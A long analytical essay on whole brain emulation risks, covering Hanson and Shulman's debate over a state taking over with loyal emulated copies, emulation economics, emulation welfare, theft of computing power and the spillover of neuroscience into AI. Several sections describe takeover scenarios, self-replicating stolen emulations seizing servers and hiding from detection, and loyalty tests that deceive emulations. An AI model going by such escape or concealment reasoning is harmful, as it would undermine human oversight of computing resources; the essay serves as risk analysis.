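| Whom does it copy? | Experts chosen for their loyalty | People chosen for their sanity and earning power |
| Do the copies stay united? | Yes, if their owners test and replace them | No, they form factions |
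| Can the leader keep its method secret? | Yes, for at least a few months | Only partly, because information leaks |
| What does the lead provide? | Researchers whom rivals cannot hire | Wealth, which rivals also have |
| How do other countries react? | They fear losing their independence | They adopt a profitable technology |

Hanson said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and that wars are rare and becoming rarer. Shulman replied that he did not think peace was impossible, but that it would require either treaties backed by inspections or trust in the leading developer's motives.

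Hanson and Shulman disagreed much less about the length of the lead. Hanson allowed for about a year, and Shulman asked him to consider a government with only six months. How much work emulations could do in six months matters more.

### Testing the thousandfold speeds

According to the forecast used earlier, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations at human speed. In six months they would do 1,000 person-years of work, as much as a company with 2,000 researchers. To do a billion person-years of work in six months, a state would need to run two billion emulations. If computing power kept doubling every two years, the world's chips would reach that capacity in about 2066, and the state would need all of them.

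Shulman's scenario also depends on how fast the emulations run, because some research has to happen in sequence. A six-month lead gives each emulation 500 years to think at a thousand times human speed, but two and a half years at five times human speed, the limit the 2026 memo estimates for current chips. In one comment, Shulman imagined emulations studying for a hundred years in eight hours, which would require about 110,000 times human speed.

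Current machines are far slower than this. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, mention a simulation of 68 billion neurons in the cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than real time. The speed of light also limits how far apart a faster machine's chips can be. At a thousand times human speed, each step that simulates a tenth of a millisecond has to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. At a million times human speed, it travels 3 centimetres, so chips that exchange signals at every step would have to be at least that close together. A model that needed only one step per millisecond would allow ten times the distance. Thousandfold speeds may therefore become possible, but probably only on much more compact computers than today's.

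Some parts of Shulman's scenario do not need fast emulations. Emulations that guard buildings, read messages or fly drones can work at human speed, and a state with a billion of them could watch its whole population. A long hardware overhang could therefore make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow even if emulations never ran much faster than people. The state would need faster researchers, or a longer lead, to conquer other countries with new technology.

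A takeover is most likely if neural modelling comes last and arrives suddenly. One team could then have a secret method while large amounts of computing power were already available to buy or seize. If scanning comes last, the models and computers are already widespread, but whoever finishes the first scan has the only scanned brain to copy. If computing power comes last, several groups probably have scans and models already, so there is less to keep secret. The advantage then goes to whoever owns the most computers, and other governments can estimate that beforehand.

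### Copies acting as a single organism

Hanson's strongest reply to the takeover scenario was that copies would quarrel. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) explained how their owners might prevent this. Shulman defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each willing to die for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save the state of an emulation that was rested and concentrating well, then start a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman estimated that this could make emulations several times more productive at tasks that take less than about an hour.

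Deletion would also keep the group united. Copies start with the same values, and each would disappear before experience could change those values much. A government could use billions of copies of one carefully tested person to staff its army, police and civil service.

People might accept such an arrangement if they cared more about their memories, values and projects continuing than about any one copy surviving. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But this is weak evidence about deletion, because a deleted copy loses whatever it has experienced since it was made, while the traveller's successor remembers everything up to the journey.

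Superorganisms might be more willing to fight than ordinary people. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies, so the attack might seem worthwhile. This assumes it could also replace their computers. At today's price of $500 million per emulation, losing 90 per cent of the computers would be crippling. The danger grows as hardware becomes cheaper, and it is greatest if there is a large hardware overhang when the first emulations appear.

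Hanson disputed the idea in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. Animals and human organisations share values closely in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that loyalty is hard to maintain at scale. Copies that learn different jobs also become different people, and there may be no way to merge what they have learnt into one mind. If their owner keeps restarting them from a single version, they lose their specialised skills, and the group innovates less. He thought contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

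Hanson's objection is stronger for research than for routine work, because a guard can start every shift from the same saved state, while a scientist has to remember last month's experiments. Shulman proposes saving a new version after the scientist has learnt something useful. That version may also have new opinions, so its owner has to test its loyalty again. Superorganisms therefore look more practical for policing than for research, which makes them better at keeping power than at gaining it through new inventions.

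Disposable copies could also appear before neural modelling is complete. Wrong learning rules would make a copy deteriorate gradually, but that would not matter to an owner who deleted every copy after an hour. If the rules for long-term learning are the last part of neural modelling to be solved, disposable copies may be the first usable kind.

Shulman also saw a possible benefit: copying might help two hostile states enforce a ban on dangerous weapons. They could form joint inspection teams from copies of people each side trusted, and let the teams look anywhere. The teams could send only short public messages, and their owners would regularly restore them to an earlier state so that they could not take military secrets home. This arrangement would also make a singleton easier to form, whether its values were good or bad.

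### An economy of copies

People could lose control of the world without any government planning it. In Hanson's emulation economy, anyone who can rent a computer for less than an emulation earns will make another copy. More copies compete for the same work, which lowers wages, and for the same computers, which raises the rent on them. Copying stops being profitable when an emulation's wage only covers its computing, electricity and other costs. Humans who do the same work have to accept that wage too, even if it would not buy them food.

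At today's computer rents, running an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, too much to threaten anyone's job. If hardware prices halved every two years, the cost would fall to about $80 an hour in 2044, comparable with a skilled professional's pay, and to about 8 cents by 2064. Wages might fall over two decades if emulation arrived in 2044, but if it arrived in 2064, they could fall as quickly as emulations learnt new jobs and companies reorganised around them. A surge in demand would raise computer rents for a while, but manufacturers would respond by building more computers.

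Hanson does not expect this to leave all humans poor. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about this economy, humans live away from the emulations' cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. Hanson assumes the economy doubles every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. If humans together still owned just a thousandth of it, they would have about four times as much as the whole world has now. But anyone without investments would depend on taxes or charity.

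Caplan doubted the growth rate, arguing that an economy doubling every month would soon run into shortages of land, resources and official permission. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming and industry. If Caplan is right, the outlook for human workers is worse, because cheap emulations could still push down wages while investments grew too slowly to make up for the lost income.

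### Could humans keep their property?

Hanson hopes that emulations will respect human property because they depend on the same laws and financial system. They will also have retired emulations to protect, and friends and relatives who are human. Caplan replied that even a small risk becomes large if emulations think fast enough. If each generation of emulations has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking human property, the chance that this happens within n generations is

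1 − 0.995ⁿ.

Caplan put the risk at about 40 per cent per human year, which he treated as roughly 100 generations. At 25 years to a generation, emulations would have to live 2,500 years in one human year. The table applies his formula to other speeds.

| Running speed | Generations per human year | Risk in one human year | Risk in 50 human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 5% |
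| 100 | 4 | 2% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 39% | Almost 100% |

In his reply, which Caplan quotes in a second Econlib post, Hanson said that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two, which is how long his emulation age lasts for humans. Caplan calculated that people would probably lose everything within about that time, and asked where the argument went wrong. Hanson's reply narrows his claim but does not answer that question.

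Caplan chose 0.5 per cent per generation only as an illustration, and he treats every generation as an independent risk, although emulations raised under a stable legal system might keep it for the same reasons their parents did. They would also have to seize land and factories in the physical world, where events move at an ordinary pace. But at 2,500 times human speed, even a tenth of Caplan's risk per generation adds up to 92 per cent over 50 years. At five times human speed, his original figure gives only 5 per cent. High running speeds therefore endanger human property, whatever the number of emulations.

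Caplan himself thought a revolt unlikely, because owners would copy humble, hard-working people who did as they were told. Shulman had noticed in 2008 that this solution creates another problem. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, trained in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their computers, so the computers' owner prepares to delete them. They have strong reason to resist, and many other emulations who expect the same fate might help. Shulman argued that owners may lose their property if they cannot make whole groups accept deletion, but that if they can, they can also use obedient emulations to take over the world.

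Hanson replied that people in poor societies have often accepted early death and extreme inequality, usually without a totalitarian government. Owners could replace old versions slowly, separate copies facing eviction, or train members of each group for several jobs so they would not all become obsolete at once. They might also offer retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. But a slowed emulation still needs all its memory, so a long retirement would be cheap only if memory was cheap.

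Owners could use Hanson's methods to control a workforce without making everyone in it fanatically loyal. This doesn't fully answer Shulman, because a government could use several of the same methods to control an army. Shulman's two outcomes also aren't fully separate, because owners might have enough control to prevent strikes for years but not enough to prevent a revolt in a crisis.

### Harm to the emulations

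The victims of a catastrophe could include emulations as well as humans, because emulations may be able to suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he gives the example of pinching a mouse's tail. If this is cruel to a living mouse, it may be cruel to an emulated one. He told Gizmodo that it might be best to assume an emulation could have the same mental processes as the original.

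Early emulations could be the worst off. A poor scan or a wrong neural model might leave an emulation with the equivalent of brain damage, and Sandberg argues that its makers would have a duty to care for it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the body's chemistry also shapes what people feel. A badly simulated body might therefore distress an emulation even if its brain model was accurate.

Bradley and Saad show how development could multiply such cases. In their invented scenario, set in 2080, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thinking is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she seems to be dreaming or psychotic, and making her coherent takes another million. The company then tests whether she is safe. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, erases her memory when she makes a bad choice,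 and uses fear to change her goals. This stage takes ten million years of her time but less than two years of the company's. Tests on groups of copies take another ten billion years of emulated time.

The company could not do this with today's computers. If all the world's AI chips together ran 2,000 emulations continuously, they would take 5,000 years to produce ten million years of experience. Developers with so little computing power would have to get most of the model right before running it, by studying cells and animals. With a large overhang, they could run millions of faulty versions and keep whichever worked best. Faulty human emulations are therefore most likely if computing power is plentiful while neural modelling is unfinished. If computing power comes last, emulated animals would bear more of the early suffering, because laboratories would spend years working with them before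 emulating humans.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company may wrong Emma, including destroying her copies, deceiving her, making her work without fair pay and denying her a vote. Many of these practices are also safety measures. Shulman's government, for example, tests copies to destruction and restores old versions to keep its emulations loyal. Treating emulations better could therefore make them harder to control and leave humans less protected.

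Deletion could become common even if computers are scarce. An owner who ran 2,000 emulations continuously and replaced each one every hour would delete about 17.5 million a year. People disagree about whether these deletions would be deaths. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) describes a view on which deleting a copy may be permissible if its memories survive elsewhere. Shulman's hourly workers would usually not meet this condition, because nobody keeps their memories of the hour. But losing an hour of memory may be much less serious than losing a life, so counting each deletion as a full death probably overstates the harm.

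Bradley and Saad argue that developers would need a strong justification even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that Emma's interests mattered as much as a human's. Mistreating a billion emulations would then be equivalent in expectation to mistreating ten million people. This calculation leaves out that the copies' chances are not independent. If emulations are conscious, probably all billion are; otherwise, nobody suffers.

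Forced work raises the same problem of scale. Hanson argues that threats of pain do not help people do creative jobs, and that most workers in history have not been slaves. Caplan points to Soviet nuclear scientists, who worked quickly and well under the threat of execution. He adds that owners would know exactly how much each copy could produce, which would make punishment more effective. His example does not show that fear works better than good pay, because the scientists had other reasons to build the bomb, but an owner might use fear simply because it cost less.

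Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that competing institutions would protect emulations better than a monopoly would. That is plausible if emulations can leave a bad employer and take their own files with them. But if companies own the emulations, competition could push companies to spend less on caring for them.

### What a gradual arrival would change

A gradual start would make a sudden takeover less likely. A team with a six-month lead but hardware for only 20 emulations would gain ten person-years of work. Slow growth would also reduce the number of faulty emulations, because developers could not afford to run millions of them. People whose jobs were at risk would have years to invest, or to vote for governments that would share the profits.

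A gradual start by itself would only delay the fall in wages. As long as hardware keeps getting cheaper and copying is unrestricted, wages will fall towards the cost of running an emulation. Caplan's risk returns if later computers run emulations thousands of times faster than people. The risks of mass deletion and forced work return too, because both become more profitable as copies get cheaper. A dictatorship staffed by loyal copies might take decades to build and still last for centuries. The long race between governments that Miller feared could even make such a dictatorship more likely.

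To prevent these harms, people would have to change the law during the delay. Bradley and Saad suggest legal protection for systems that might be conscious, and a tax that rises with the evidence that a system is conscious and with how harshly it is treated. Such laws would be easiest to pass while emulations were few and expensive, before industries depended on their unpaid work.

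## Stolen computing power, stolen minds and open research

Laws that limit copying or protect emulations only work if owners control what their computers run. A thief who has broken into a data centre can ignore a tax on emulations or a ban on mistreating them. Eckersley and Sandberg see a strong connection between the danger of emulation and the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security.

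They describe the contest in terms of property rights in "CPU cycles", the clock ticks during which a processor does its calculations. They are concerned with whether an owner can actually keep other people from using a computer, whatever the law says.

### From stolen computers to stolen people

Criminals who had an emulation could multiply their workforce by stealing processor time, because each extra copy needs more of it to run. Today they can use a hijacked server to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. With an emulation, they could use the server to run a worker who could then help them break into the next one.

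Anyone who steals an emulation's file can copy the person and also gets any passwords and trade secrets that person knew. The original keeps running after the theft, so its owner may not notice. The file is all that a government with plenty of computers would need to steal, but a gang that already had an emulation would only be short of processor time to run more copies.

The size of the file offers some protection against theft. A model that can learn is estimated to take up 3.5 petabytes, which a thief would need about a month to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. That gives a guard time to spot the traffic. But an insider could carry the file out on about 120 hard disks of 30 terabytes each.

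Shulman expected the incentives for piracy to be greater than for any existing software, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of a business's costs. Competition would increase these incentives, because once wages barely cover the cost of computing, an employer who steals the computing can undercut everyone who pays for it.

Patents and copyright might discourage piracy, but Shulman thought enforcing them would raise great ethical and practical difficulties. He suggested that a superorganism, whose members share stable values, could restrain its own copying without the courts. That would stop members from flooding the market with copies of themselves, but a thief with a stolen file could still restart the same copy again and again until a lie or a threat persuaded it to cooperate.

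*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the fear of having one's mind run on an operating system controlled by somebody with other interests, and adds that this may trouble people more if they believe the emulation would really be them. If emulations were often stolen, fewer people might agree to become templates, which would make the first emulations less varied.

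### When owners can keep their computers, and when they cannot

Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over processor time. The number of emulations a group can run then depends on the hardware it owns or rents. Governments can estimate one another's strength by counting chips, and a country that wants more emulations has to buy or build more computers, which takes time and is hard to hide. Many dangers remain. For example, a government could still fill its own data centres with loyal copies, and wages could still fall.

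*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* argues that the arrival of emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. One of its scenarios is "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm. In that scenario, the number of chips a country owns would be a poor guide to its power, because a country with few computers and excellent hackers might run more emulations than a country with many computers.

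Each side would also have a reason to strike first. An attacker could erase the emulations in a data centre without damaging the machines, then run its own emulations on them. A government that waited might lose both its emulated soldiers and the hardware, which its enemy could use to run more of its own. Even defensive measures could cause alarm, because a state that broke into a rival's network to look for signs of an attack would appear to be preparing one.

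A simple formula shows how much can depend on a small difference in security. Suppose a thief starts with M₀ emulations running on stolen computers. Each month, every emulation helps to seize enough computing power for r more, while owners recover a fraction q of what the thief holds. After t months the number is

M = M₀ × (1 + r − q)ᵗ.

With the invented values M₀ = 20, r = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the 20 stolen emulations grow to about 1,600 in two years. If owners recover 60 per cent a month instead of 30, fewer than two are left after the same period. The number of stolen emulations rises when r is greater than q and falls when r is smaller.

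Neither number would stay fixed. Attackers would take the easiest machines first, so r would probably fall. A thousand copies of one hacker trying the same trick would achieve little more than one copy, because a defence that stops the first attempt will usually stop the rest. To do better, the copies would have to learn different methods, which takes time.

Defenders could copy their best people too, and they would start with most of the computers. If thieves held 1 per cent of the world's computing power and the owners of the rest used a tenth of theirs for security, emulated defenders would outnumber emulated thieves by about ten to one. However, the defenders would have to protect every machine against thieves who needed to find only one weakness at a time.

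### How an overhang helps thieves

Which milestone comes last affects how much a successful thief can do. On today's hardware, one emulation would need about 20,000 AI chips, which rent for about $40,000 an hour. An owner would soon notice that much capacity was missing. After a long hardware overhang, the same theft might cost the owner less than a dollar an hour.

The table extends the earlier estimates, assuming that computing power per dollar doubles every two years and that the world does not increase its spending on AI chips. The last column shows what a thief could run with a thousandth of those chips.

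| Year emulation arrives | Hourly rent of the hardware for one emulation | Emulations on 0.1% of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40,000 | 2 |
| 2036 | $1,250 | 64 |
| 2046 | $40 | 2,000 |
| 2056 | $1.20 | 66,000 |
| 2066 | $0.04 | 2 million |

Distance is another obstacle for thieves while hardware is scarce. At human speed, the chips running an emulation have to exchange signals every tenth of a millisecond. In that time, light in an optical fibre can travel only about 10 kilometres and back. A thief therefore could not run a human-speed emulation on idle chips in distant cities. They would need thousands of connected chips in one place, or would have to settle for a much slower emulation.

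This obstacle would gradually disappear. If the capacity of each chip also doubled every two years, an emulation would fit on about 20 chips by 2046 and on one by about 2055. Thieves could then hide copies in ordinary server rooms, where staff might mistake a missing chip for a fault. They could also mistreat the copies without anyone finding out.

Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes whole brain emulation, doubts that a hostile emulation could hide. It argues that electricity use and suspicious hardware purchases would reveal the emulation unless it ran in one of a few very large data centres, which people monitor constantly. This argument is convincing for early emulations on scarce hardware. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw up to about 14 megawatts before cooling. But an emulation that fits on one chip might use no more power than a kettle,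 and thieves who use other people's computers do not buy hardware or pay for electricity.

Poor security therefore strengthens the case for wanting computing power to be the last milestone. If scanning or neural modelling comes last, good security matters most on the day emulations arrive, when people have had the least practice in protecting them. If computing power comes last, owners have years to learn from thefts that involve only a few copies.

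### Should researchers publish their work?

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that making emulation technology open would make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations. If computer insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", openness may be more dangerous. They tentatively favour open scientific methods and free, open-source software because there are some arguments that good security may be achievable.

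If computers are secure, open research has a clear advantage. The takeover that Shulman described in 2008 requires a team with a secret method, and publishing the method removes that lead. Many groups could start at about the same time, each limited by the computers it owned. Outsiders could also check the software. Shulman wanted joint inspection teams from rival states to run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. Both sides could trust the program more easily because they could read its code.

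If computers are insecure, thieves of computing power could run an open-source emulator instead of having to write or steal one. They would still need a brain scan, which the software would not include, but they could scan a willing member of their own group or pay a laboratory to do it.

If attackers can break into almost any computer, they can probably break into the laboratory that keeps the method secret. Secrecy might then stop ordinary criminals but not the best-equipped intelligence agencies, which would gain the lead that openness was meant to prevent. Eckersley and Sandberg's warning about openness better fits a mixed case, in which a laboratory can protect a few isolated machines but the owners of millions of ordinary servers cannot protect theirs. Secrecy would work in that case, and publication would put a great deal of poorly guarded computing power within reach of thieves.

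A large overhang makes it harder to decide whether to publish a method. When many computers are available to run emulations, keeping the method secret gives its owner more power, but publishing it gives thieves more to steal. If computing power is scarce, publishing is much less risky, since few people could run an emulation even if they had stolen the software.

### Judging the balance

AI may change computer security long before anyone runs an emulation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect the balance between attackers and defenders. It concludes that computer security is too varied for AI to simply favour one or the other. It is therefore plausible that some computers will become easier to protect while others become easier to steal.

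Counting software flaws would not show whether attackers or defenders are winning. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers record 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and that attackers exploit 1 per cent of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000, although the share stays the same. Neither figure measures how much processor time attackers took, since one flaw might open a single machine and another a million.

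Finding security flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them, and flaws could be found faster than they are fixed. Emulated programmers could help write the fixes, but someone would still have to install them, and attackers could use stolen emulations to search the same code for weaknesses.

Open-source software partly supports Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for openness, because outside researchers can examine the code and report flaws. But attackers can read the code too, so the benefit depends on how quickly defenders act on those reports.

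Attackers today work at roughly the pace of ordinary people and current AI, which gives defenders an advantage they might lose in a world with emulations. In five days, an emulated hacker running at five times human speed would do 25 days of work, and one running at a thousand times human speed would do almost 14 years of work. Emulated defenders could write fixes just as quickly, but many servers would stay exposed until their owners installed the fixes.

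Owners can also disconnect their computers until a fix is ready. Doing this to a data centre full of emulations could be more disruptive than closing a website for a weekend, because the owner would have to cut the emulations off from the outside world or pause them. Pausing need not harm them if somebody restarts them later, but an attacker who could force a shutdown could put thousands of workers or soldiers out of action without stealing any.

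It remains unclear whether good security is achievable, and publication cannot be undone. Researchers could still share neural models of worms, flies and mice, which would help others find mistakes and warn governments of progress. Before releasing software that can run a human emulation, they could wait to see whether owners can protect existing computers. They have much less reason to publish human scans, since anyone who downloaded one would have a copy of a person.

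## What partial understanding of the brain gives to AI

AI developers might find neural models of worms, flies and mice useful. One learning rule or circuit design could improve an AI system that is otherwise nothing like a brain, and developers could use it without a scan of a human brain or a faithful model of any person. Work towards emulation could therefore lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone can emulate a person.

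An emulation needs every essential part of its brain model to work, whereas AI developers can use the parts that help them and build artificial substitutes for the rest. Suppose emulation requires ten discoveries, each equally likely to come at any time between 2030 and 2060. On average, the last one comes in 2057. If any three of the ten were enough to build a brain-inspired AGI, developers would have them by about 2038, 19 years earlier. If they needed nine, they would have them less than three years before the tenth discovery completed the set for emulation. The risk of this spillover therefore depends on how much of the brain developers would have to understand before the knowledge became valuable.

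### Understanding that runs ahead of scanning

Bostrom (2014) notes in *Superintelligence* that researchers with poor scanners and weak computers would need a better understanding of the brain to compensate. Slow scanning therefore makes spillover more likely. It makes researchers rely more on system-level understanding of why circuits produce thought and learning, which is the knowledge AI developers can use most directly. It also gives developers longer to use that knowledge before the first emulation, because nobody can emulate a person without a scan. If researchers worked out how the cortex learns in 2040 but could not scan a human brain until 2060, AI developers would have a 20-year start. If laboratories already had scans and fast enough computers in 2040, the first emulation might follow within a few years.

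Bostrom lists open questions whose answers could help AI, such as how neurons encode information and how the brain represents concepts. Another is whether the cortex repeats a standard processing unit and, if so, how those units learn. Researchers might answer this by studying one small piece of cortex, long before they could model the other brain regions a person needs.

### Bostrom's ranking and the 2011 workshop

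Bostrom considers a case in which emulation would be the best route to machine intelligence, "synthetic" AI built without copying the brain the second best, and brain-inspired AI the worst. Pushing for emulation might then lead to brain-inspired AI, when leaving emulation alone would have led to synthetic AI. He calls such a link between two technologies a "technology coupling" and says its strength in this case is debatable. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation the same year, he predicted that emulation research would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI first, then produce a distorted, roughly human mind, and only later a faithful copy.

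His argument comes down to an inequality. Let E, S and N be the chances of a good outcome from emulation, synthetic AI and brain-inspired AI, and let p be the chance that a push for emulation produces brain-inspired AI first. If synthetic AI would otherwise come first, the push is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × E + p × N > S.

Suppose, using invented values, that the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent if emulation comes first, 50 per cent if synthetic AI does and 40 per cent if brain-inspired AI does. If synthetic AI would otherwise come first, a push for emulation improves the chance of a good outcome only if the probability that it leads to brain-inspired AI instead is below 50 per cent. If that probability is 85 per cent, the push lowers the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 43 per cent. To justify a push at that level of risk, emulation's advantage over synthetic AI would have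 to be almost six times as large as brain-inspired AI's disadvantage.

The ranking is plausible if engineers copy a mechanism from the brain without knowing why it works. The resulting AI would have neither an emulation's human motives nor a design its engineers understood. But the ranking also depends on synthetic AI being easier to understand, and today's large neural networks make that less plausible. Engineers choose how to train these networks, but nobody designs the internal workings that training produces.

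Discussions of this risk often cite an estimate of 85 per cent from a 2011 workshop. The primary source is the Singularity Institute's *Singularity Summit 2011 Workshop Report*, which describes a two-day meeting after the institute's conference. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report, quotes its main conclusion, that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. Participants gave most weight to timing. They thought a push for emulation would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that this would reduce the chance of a good outcome. The report acknowledges "many shortcomings in the design of this expert elicitation".

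The discussion also quotes an estimate of roughly 14 per cent for the chance of a "win" if AI built from scratch came first. It does not contain the 85 per cent figure that circulates as the chance that brain-inspired AI will arrive before emulation. That figure could be the chance if people push for emulation, which is p in the inequality, or the chance whatever they do. Without knowing which, we can't use it to tell whether emulation research is harmful. It is also different from the 86 per cent chance of failure that the 14 per cent estimate implies, which is about how well things go rather than what comes first. In any case, the 85 per cent figure is the judgement of a small group, made before most of the advances behind today's AI.

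One commenter doubted this reasoning, arguing that the step from simulating neurons to building intelligence out of them might be about as hard as the step from making transistors to building ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, that the brain shows how to arrange them, and that some of its subsystems are simpler than the whole. These are reasons brain-inspired AI could come first, but they do not support a probability as high as 85 per cent.

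### The danger of getting partway

One critic of emulation research argues in four steps that solving nearly all of the emulation problem would be very good for humanity, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of it would be quite bad.

1. A brain has many parts that differ in size, speed, rarity and complexity, so researchers will learn to model some of them long before others.
2. A partial emulation could already contain something that makes human brains powerful. It need not talk or look like a mind, and could be as small as an accurate long-term model of one neuron.
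3. AI companies are better at turning such findings into products than emulation researchers are at completing a human mind.
4. A project is therefore much more likely to speed up dangerous AI than to produce an emulation in time to help.

The critic considers several ways around this. Researchers could use machine learning to fill the gaps in a brain model, but it would be easier to train the model to be useful than to be human. The model might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then become less human as its artificial learning rules took effect. A single secret project could keep its partial results from AI companies, but only if it stayed secret through many years of difficult research. Researchers could also leave out long-term learning, but the critic thinks the resulting emulation would be about as useful as a modern language model.

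There is already some demand for this knowledge. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, employs a neuroscientist who hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". But if Flourish found the algorithm first, emulation research would have less dangerous knowledge left to uncover, and the critic accepts that a race to complete an emulation might then be worthwhile.

The limits of 5 and 95 per cent are illustrative rather than measured. The critic also concedes that neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI so far, and attributes this to how little of the brain anyone has modelled. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the argument without a past example of the harm the critic predicts.

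A percentage also doesn't show which part of the problem researchers have solved. A laboratory with 10,000 brain scans and no working neural model would have completed a large part of the work, but an AI company might learn little from that work.

### What wiring maps reveal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made a similar point in 2023. He divides the brain into parts that learn on a large scale, including the cortex and cerebellum, and parts that mostly do other things, especially the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which helps control drives such as hunger. Byrnes believes the second group also produces the instincts behind human social behaviour.

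Byrnes compares a wiring map of the cortex to a list of the numbers inside a trained AI model. The list records what the model has learnt but shows only indirectly how the model learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and a map could help researchers work out what each one does. He therefore expects mapping to reveal more about human motivation than about the brain's learning algorithms.

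Byrnes wants researchers to understand motivation before they understand the cortex. If they understood the cortex first, engineers could build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to give it anything like compassion. He thinks neuroscience is moving in the wrong order, because most researchers with a talent for algorithms study the brain's learning regions.

The 2026 study of the elephantnose fish is a partial exception to his claim, because a wiring map helped explain how a circuit learns. But the team also needed other data about the circuit, which fits his view that a map reveals a learning method only indirectly. The critic of emulation research also accepts, with little confidence, that mapping may do more good than harm.

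Byrnes doubts that having brain scans ready would make emulation arrive before brain-like AI. Once people understand the brain well enough to emulate it, he argues, they can also build brain-like AI, and somebody probably will. Stored scans would at least keep the gap between the two short, and a very secretive project might then have emulations to itself for a few years. But translating a person's memories into a form computers can use might delay emulation further, as might measuring chemistry that a wiring map leaves out.

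His argument favours scanning but does not cover neural modelling, which includes finding the rules by which synapses learn. Speeding up neural modelling would shorten the hardware overhang but increase the risk of spillover. Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for early scanning largely avoids this conflict.

### Copying the brain without learning its algorithms

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Sandberg discussed the same risk with Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies. They concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI much, since emulation need not uncover the brain's algorithms. In his opening talk, Koene had raised the opposite possibility, that such research might give AI developers insights into intelligence they would otherwise never find.

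These views are compatible because researchers may learn something that emulation does not require. For example, to find out why an emulation fails to learn, they would test which cells and connections affect its learning. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, point out that hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience speed up both emulation and brain-like AI. They suggest comparing how much each investment would speed up the two technologies.

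Neural modelling is probably the hardest of these investments to confine to emulation. An AI company may have little interest in a catalogue of ion channels, but it could use a synaptic rule that lets a network learn from very few examples, even if nobody knew why the rule worked.

### How much neuroscience still contributes to AI

The 2026 memo sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much they owe to neuroscience. Two have a strong connection: the original idea of a neural network, and the convolutional networks of 1989, whose method of processing images was partly inspired by biological vision. Five have a weak connection and 13 have none, including the transformer design behind large language models. Some of the weak connections are disputable. Bostrom lists reinforcement learning as a technique AI took from the study of animals, but the memo argues that one of the main reinforcement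 learning methods also came from mathematics, and that neuroscientists linked it to dopamine only afterwards.

The memo then estimates how much an extra $100 million for emulation research would speed up AI. Let F be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, N the annual spending on relevant neuroscience, and T the number of years until AGI. The extra money is a fraction $100 million / (N × T) of relevant spending before AGI, and neuroscience as a whole contributes F × T years of progress. When these are multiplied, T cancels:

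years saved = F × $100 million / N.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress from neuroscience (F) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of annual relevant spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time saved | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The estimate of about a day therefore assumes that AI will continue to draw little from neuroscience, and that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar of relevant neuroscience. To allow for a surprise, the memo assumes a 20 per cent chance per decade of a neuroscience breakthrough that saves five years. That averages one year saved per decade, the same as the high value of F. With the central spending share, the money spent on emulation would then save about two and a half days.

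The critic would reject the second assumption, because emulation research directly targets the mechanisms that AI developers might want. If this research were ten times as useful to them as average neuroscience, the central estimate would rise to about eight days. A small average acceleration can also reflect a small chance of a serious event. A roughly 1 in 2,400 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years has the same average effect as a certain acceleration of 0.8 days.

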